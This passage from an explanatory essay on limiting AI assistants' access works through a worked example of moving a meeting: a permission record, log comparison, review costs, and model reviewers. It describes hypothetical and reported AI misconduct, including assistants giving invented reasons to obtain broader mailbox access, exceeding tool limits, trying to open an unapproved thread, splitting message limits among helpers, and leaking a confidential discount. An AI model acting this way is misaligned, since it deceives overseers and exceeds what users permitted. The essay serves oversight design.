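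| Importance to core functionality (here, the task) | Low: almost none of the mail concerns this meeting | High: the assistant needs the times to choose a slot |
| Risk if every assistant doing this task had the access | Very high: each could read and send anything | Lower: each could expose two conversations and one week's availability |
| Narrower alternative | Yes: the reduced request | Possibly, as the record below shows |

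The assistant can't name the two threads at first because it doesn't know which ones matter. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests approving a limited search before approving the full plan. Dana's assistant could open Tuesday's calendar entry to find the guests' names, then see the subject lines of their messages from the past two weeks. It could then pick out the relevant threads and submit this record:

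| | 1. Read mail | 2. Check the week | 3. Send messages | 4. Move the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Resource** | One thread with Priya and one with Tom | Dana's calendar, Monday to Friday | Dana's mail account | Tuesday's calendar entry |
| **Operation** | Read | See free and busy times | Write once to Priya and once to Tom, then send both an updated invitation | Change the day and time |
| **Reason** | The threads say when Priya and Tom are free | Dana must be free too | Both guests must agree to the new time | Dana asked for this change |
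| **Narrower alternative and why it fails** | Subject lines do not show the times | Checking only the days Priya offered leaves no fallback if Tom is away | Drafts would work, but Dana would have to send them | A suggested time would leave the old entry in place |
| **Duration** | 24 hours | 24 hours | Three messages or 24 hours, whichever ends first | One change within 24 hours |
| **Lost if refused** | Dana must type in the times | The new time may clash with another meeting | Dana must write to both guests | Dana must edit the entry |

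The request now covers only two mail threads, one week of calendar and three outgoing messages. The third message is the updated invitation, which a calendar program may send automatically when an entry changes. If the assistant had declared only the calendar change, the record would have left out a message to two people.

Here the user defines the core purpose rather than a developer, so the assistant has less room to make a request look necessary. But the form must quote Dana's own words, because if the assistant could paraphrase "move Tuesday's meeting" as "look after Dana's clients", access to the whole mailbox would begin to sound reasonable.

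### What software can check

Software can check much of this record without understanding the reasons:

- Each action in the plan has a matching entry in the record.
- Both threads include a guest of Tuesday's meeting.
- The calendar dates fall within the week Dana specified.
- The three messages go only to Priya and Tom.
- Every permission has an end date or a limit on its use.

Common reasons, such as finding a meeting time, could have codes like Apple's, with standard limits attached to each. Peer comparison, which Google used to warn developers, could flag a request for the whole mailbox if few other plans for moving meetings include that request.

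The narrower alternatives need more judgement, because a reviewer has to decide how much inconvenience justifies more access. Limiting the assistant to drafts would give Dana control over every message, but Dana may be using an assistant to avoid sending them. Checking only the days Priya offered would reveal less of the calendar, but the assistant might have to ask for access again.

Sometimes no single request is the narrowest. Dana's assistant could learn when Tom is free from his emails or his calendar, and neither option is a smaller version of the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found no single narrowest option for 3.2% of tasks using Google's permissions and about 30% to 33% of tasks using Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft services. Ranking permissions by level often doesn't settle the choice. Microsoft's scale gives the same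 level to one set of permissions that reaches 11 functions and another that reaches 355.

### Comparing the log with the record

Approving the record protects Dana only if the mail and calendar services enforce its limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* warns that approved limits can be lost if the system converts them into a general permission to send mail, so Dana's mail service needs the list of approved recipients and the three-message limit.

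The mail service must also count the messages itself. If the assistant gives the job to two helpers and allows each three messages, they could send six without either breaking its limit. A retry after a timeout could also send Priya the same message twice.

Written instructions alone are not enough to keep a model within its limits. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models chose tools for 1,543 requests involving email, shopping and files. Each model had written instructions on what it was allowed to do. Depending on the model, 44% to 61% of choices included a tool outside the smallest set sufficient for the request. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice, so software outside the model must enforce them.

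After the task, a reviewer can compare the record with the services' logs. In Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, the proposed system keeps a log of permissions and their use that can be added to but not rewritten. For Dana's task, the comparison might look like this:

| Declared | Logged | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Read two threads | Read both | Checks that they contained the guests' available times |
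| Check five days | Checked Wednesday to Friday | Considers allowing only three days next time |
| Send three messages | Sent three, to the approved recipients | Reads a sample |
| Change one entry | Changed one | Nothing further |
| No other access | Tried to open a third thread, and the mail service refused | Investigates the attempt |

The log must come from the services, because an assistant that exceeds its limits might also omit that from its own report. To judge whether the assistant needed the access it used, the reviewer can open the threads and check whether the stated reason was true.

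### The cost of reviewing plans

A store can review one version of an app and rely on the result for every installation of that version. If the review takes two hours and 100,000 people install the app, it takes up less than a tenth of a second per installation. An AI plan usually serves one task. If a company's assistants produce 2,000 plans a day and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews would take about 67 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than eight people. Dana could review the plan instead, but two minutes of reading would use up much of the time saved by having the assistant move the meeting.

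The company could reduce the work by reviewing classes of task, or by reviewing only unusual requests. The table uses figures invented for the comparison, in which 40 classes cover 95% of the plans, each class takes two hours to review, and software flags 3% of plans as unusual.

| What people review | Reviewer time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every plan | 67 hours a day | Tired reviewers may approve plans without reading them properly |
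| Classes of task | 80 hours at the start, then about 3 hours a day for the 100 plans outside any class | A harmful plan may fit an approved class |
| Only unusual requests | 2 hours a day for 60 plans | Nobody questions an over-request that most plans share |

Reviewing every plan may provide less protection than one would expect from the hours it takes. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but Sharma and colleagues argue that users who must confirm every call will switch on automatic approval.

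Reviewing classes of task comes closest to what app stores do. A class for moving meetings might allow two threads with the guests, one week of calendar, and messages only to those guests. Software could then approve Dana's plan without a person reading it. Under the assumptions above, the company would recover the initial 80 hours in less than two days. But it would have to review a class again when one of the class's tools changed.

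Reviewers' time is probably best spent approving classes for routine work and reading individual requests that exceed them. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the plans that software approves, because harm from a badly designed class would otherwise go unnoticed there.

#### Using a model as the reviewer

A model could read every plan cheaply, but it might not judge them well. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agreed with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals was better. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error was about 10 percentage points, so even the best model was not clearly better than chance, which would give 50%.

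Judging research proposals is probably much harder than judging whether moving a meeting requires access to the whole mailbox. The models may also have had too little opportunity to think. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the human reviewers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering. Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, so a two-minute review by one person may not be reliable when a plan requires judgement.

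*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes tests in which leading models had to decide what access a task needed, and they both withheld necessary access and granted unnecessary access. It also cites a result from Anthropic, whose automated permission check missed about nine of 52 overeager actions (17%). A model reviewer could still help find doubtful plans, as long as its approval does not remove the limits that the services enforce.

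### When the stated reason is not the real one

An assistant can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its choice. Suppose Dana's assistant requests access to her whole mailbox because broad access usually helped it finish tasks during training. It could write that "Priya may have mentioned other dates in older messages". That reason sounds specific and might be true, but it isn't why the assistant made the request.

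Models have given misleading accounts of their reasoning in experiments. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models given the correct answer as a hint often invented a derivation without mentioning the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes research in which models denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably influenced their answers. Such explanations are not necessarily deliberate lies, since a model may produce a plausible account without access to what caused its answer.

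More encouragingly, *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts. But that study used only one kind of hint, on one set of test questions. The trend may also be unfavourable, since the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. None of this shows how often a model would give an insincere reason on a permission form.

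Reviewers don't always need to know an assistant's real reason for requesting access. If Priya's available times are in the thread, the assistant needs to read it, whatever led it to ask. An insincere reason matters more when a reviewer can't check it, such as a claim that older messages might mention other dates. A form should therefore require reasons that a reviewer can check against the task or the data. Pirch and colleagues similarly recommend tying agents' permissions to behaviour that people can observe.

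Limits on access also work whether or not the assistant is honest. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential the system never issued, however sophisticated its reasoning. If the mail service opens only two threads, the assistant can't read a third by inventing a better justification. The service's log will also record what the assistant did, whatever it later claims.

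This protection doesn't cover misuse of the access the assistant does receive. Tom's thread might mention the largest discount he would offer Priya, and the assistant could reveal it in its message to her. The message would go to an approved recipient and stay within the limit of three, so every automatic check would pass. The log would help Dana discover the leak, but cancelling the assistant's permission would not recall the message.

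Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's design would prevent this by forbidding an agent from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to send information out or change something outside in a single session. Extra access uses up part of a limited budget. It uses one and a half times the usual amount when the session has one of these three properties and three times the usual amount when it has two. The system always refuses the third.

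Dana's reduced plan still has all three: Priya's email comes from outside, Tom's thread is confidential, and the assistant can send mail. Under this rule, the assistant could only prepare drafts, the alternative it had dismissed as inconvenient, and Dana would have to send the messages and invitation and move the calendar entry. A less strict system could let the assistant send a fixed message in which only the day and time varied.

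Limits also can't correct a bad approval. If a reviewer grants the whole mailbox because of the line about older messages, the mail service will enforce a limit that is far too wide. Even well-judged approvals can add up to broad access. An assistant that reads two new threads each working day will have read about 500 in a year. A reviewer who sees only one plan at a time would not notice the total, so the company would need to track it for each assistant.
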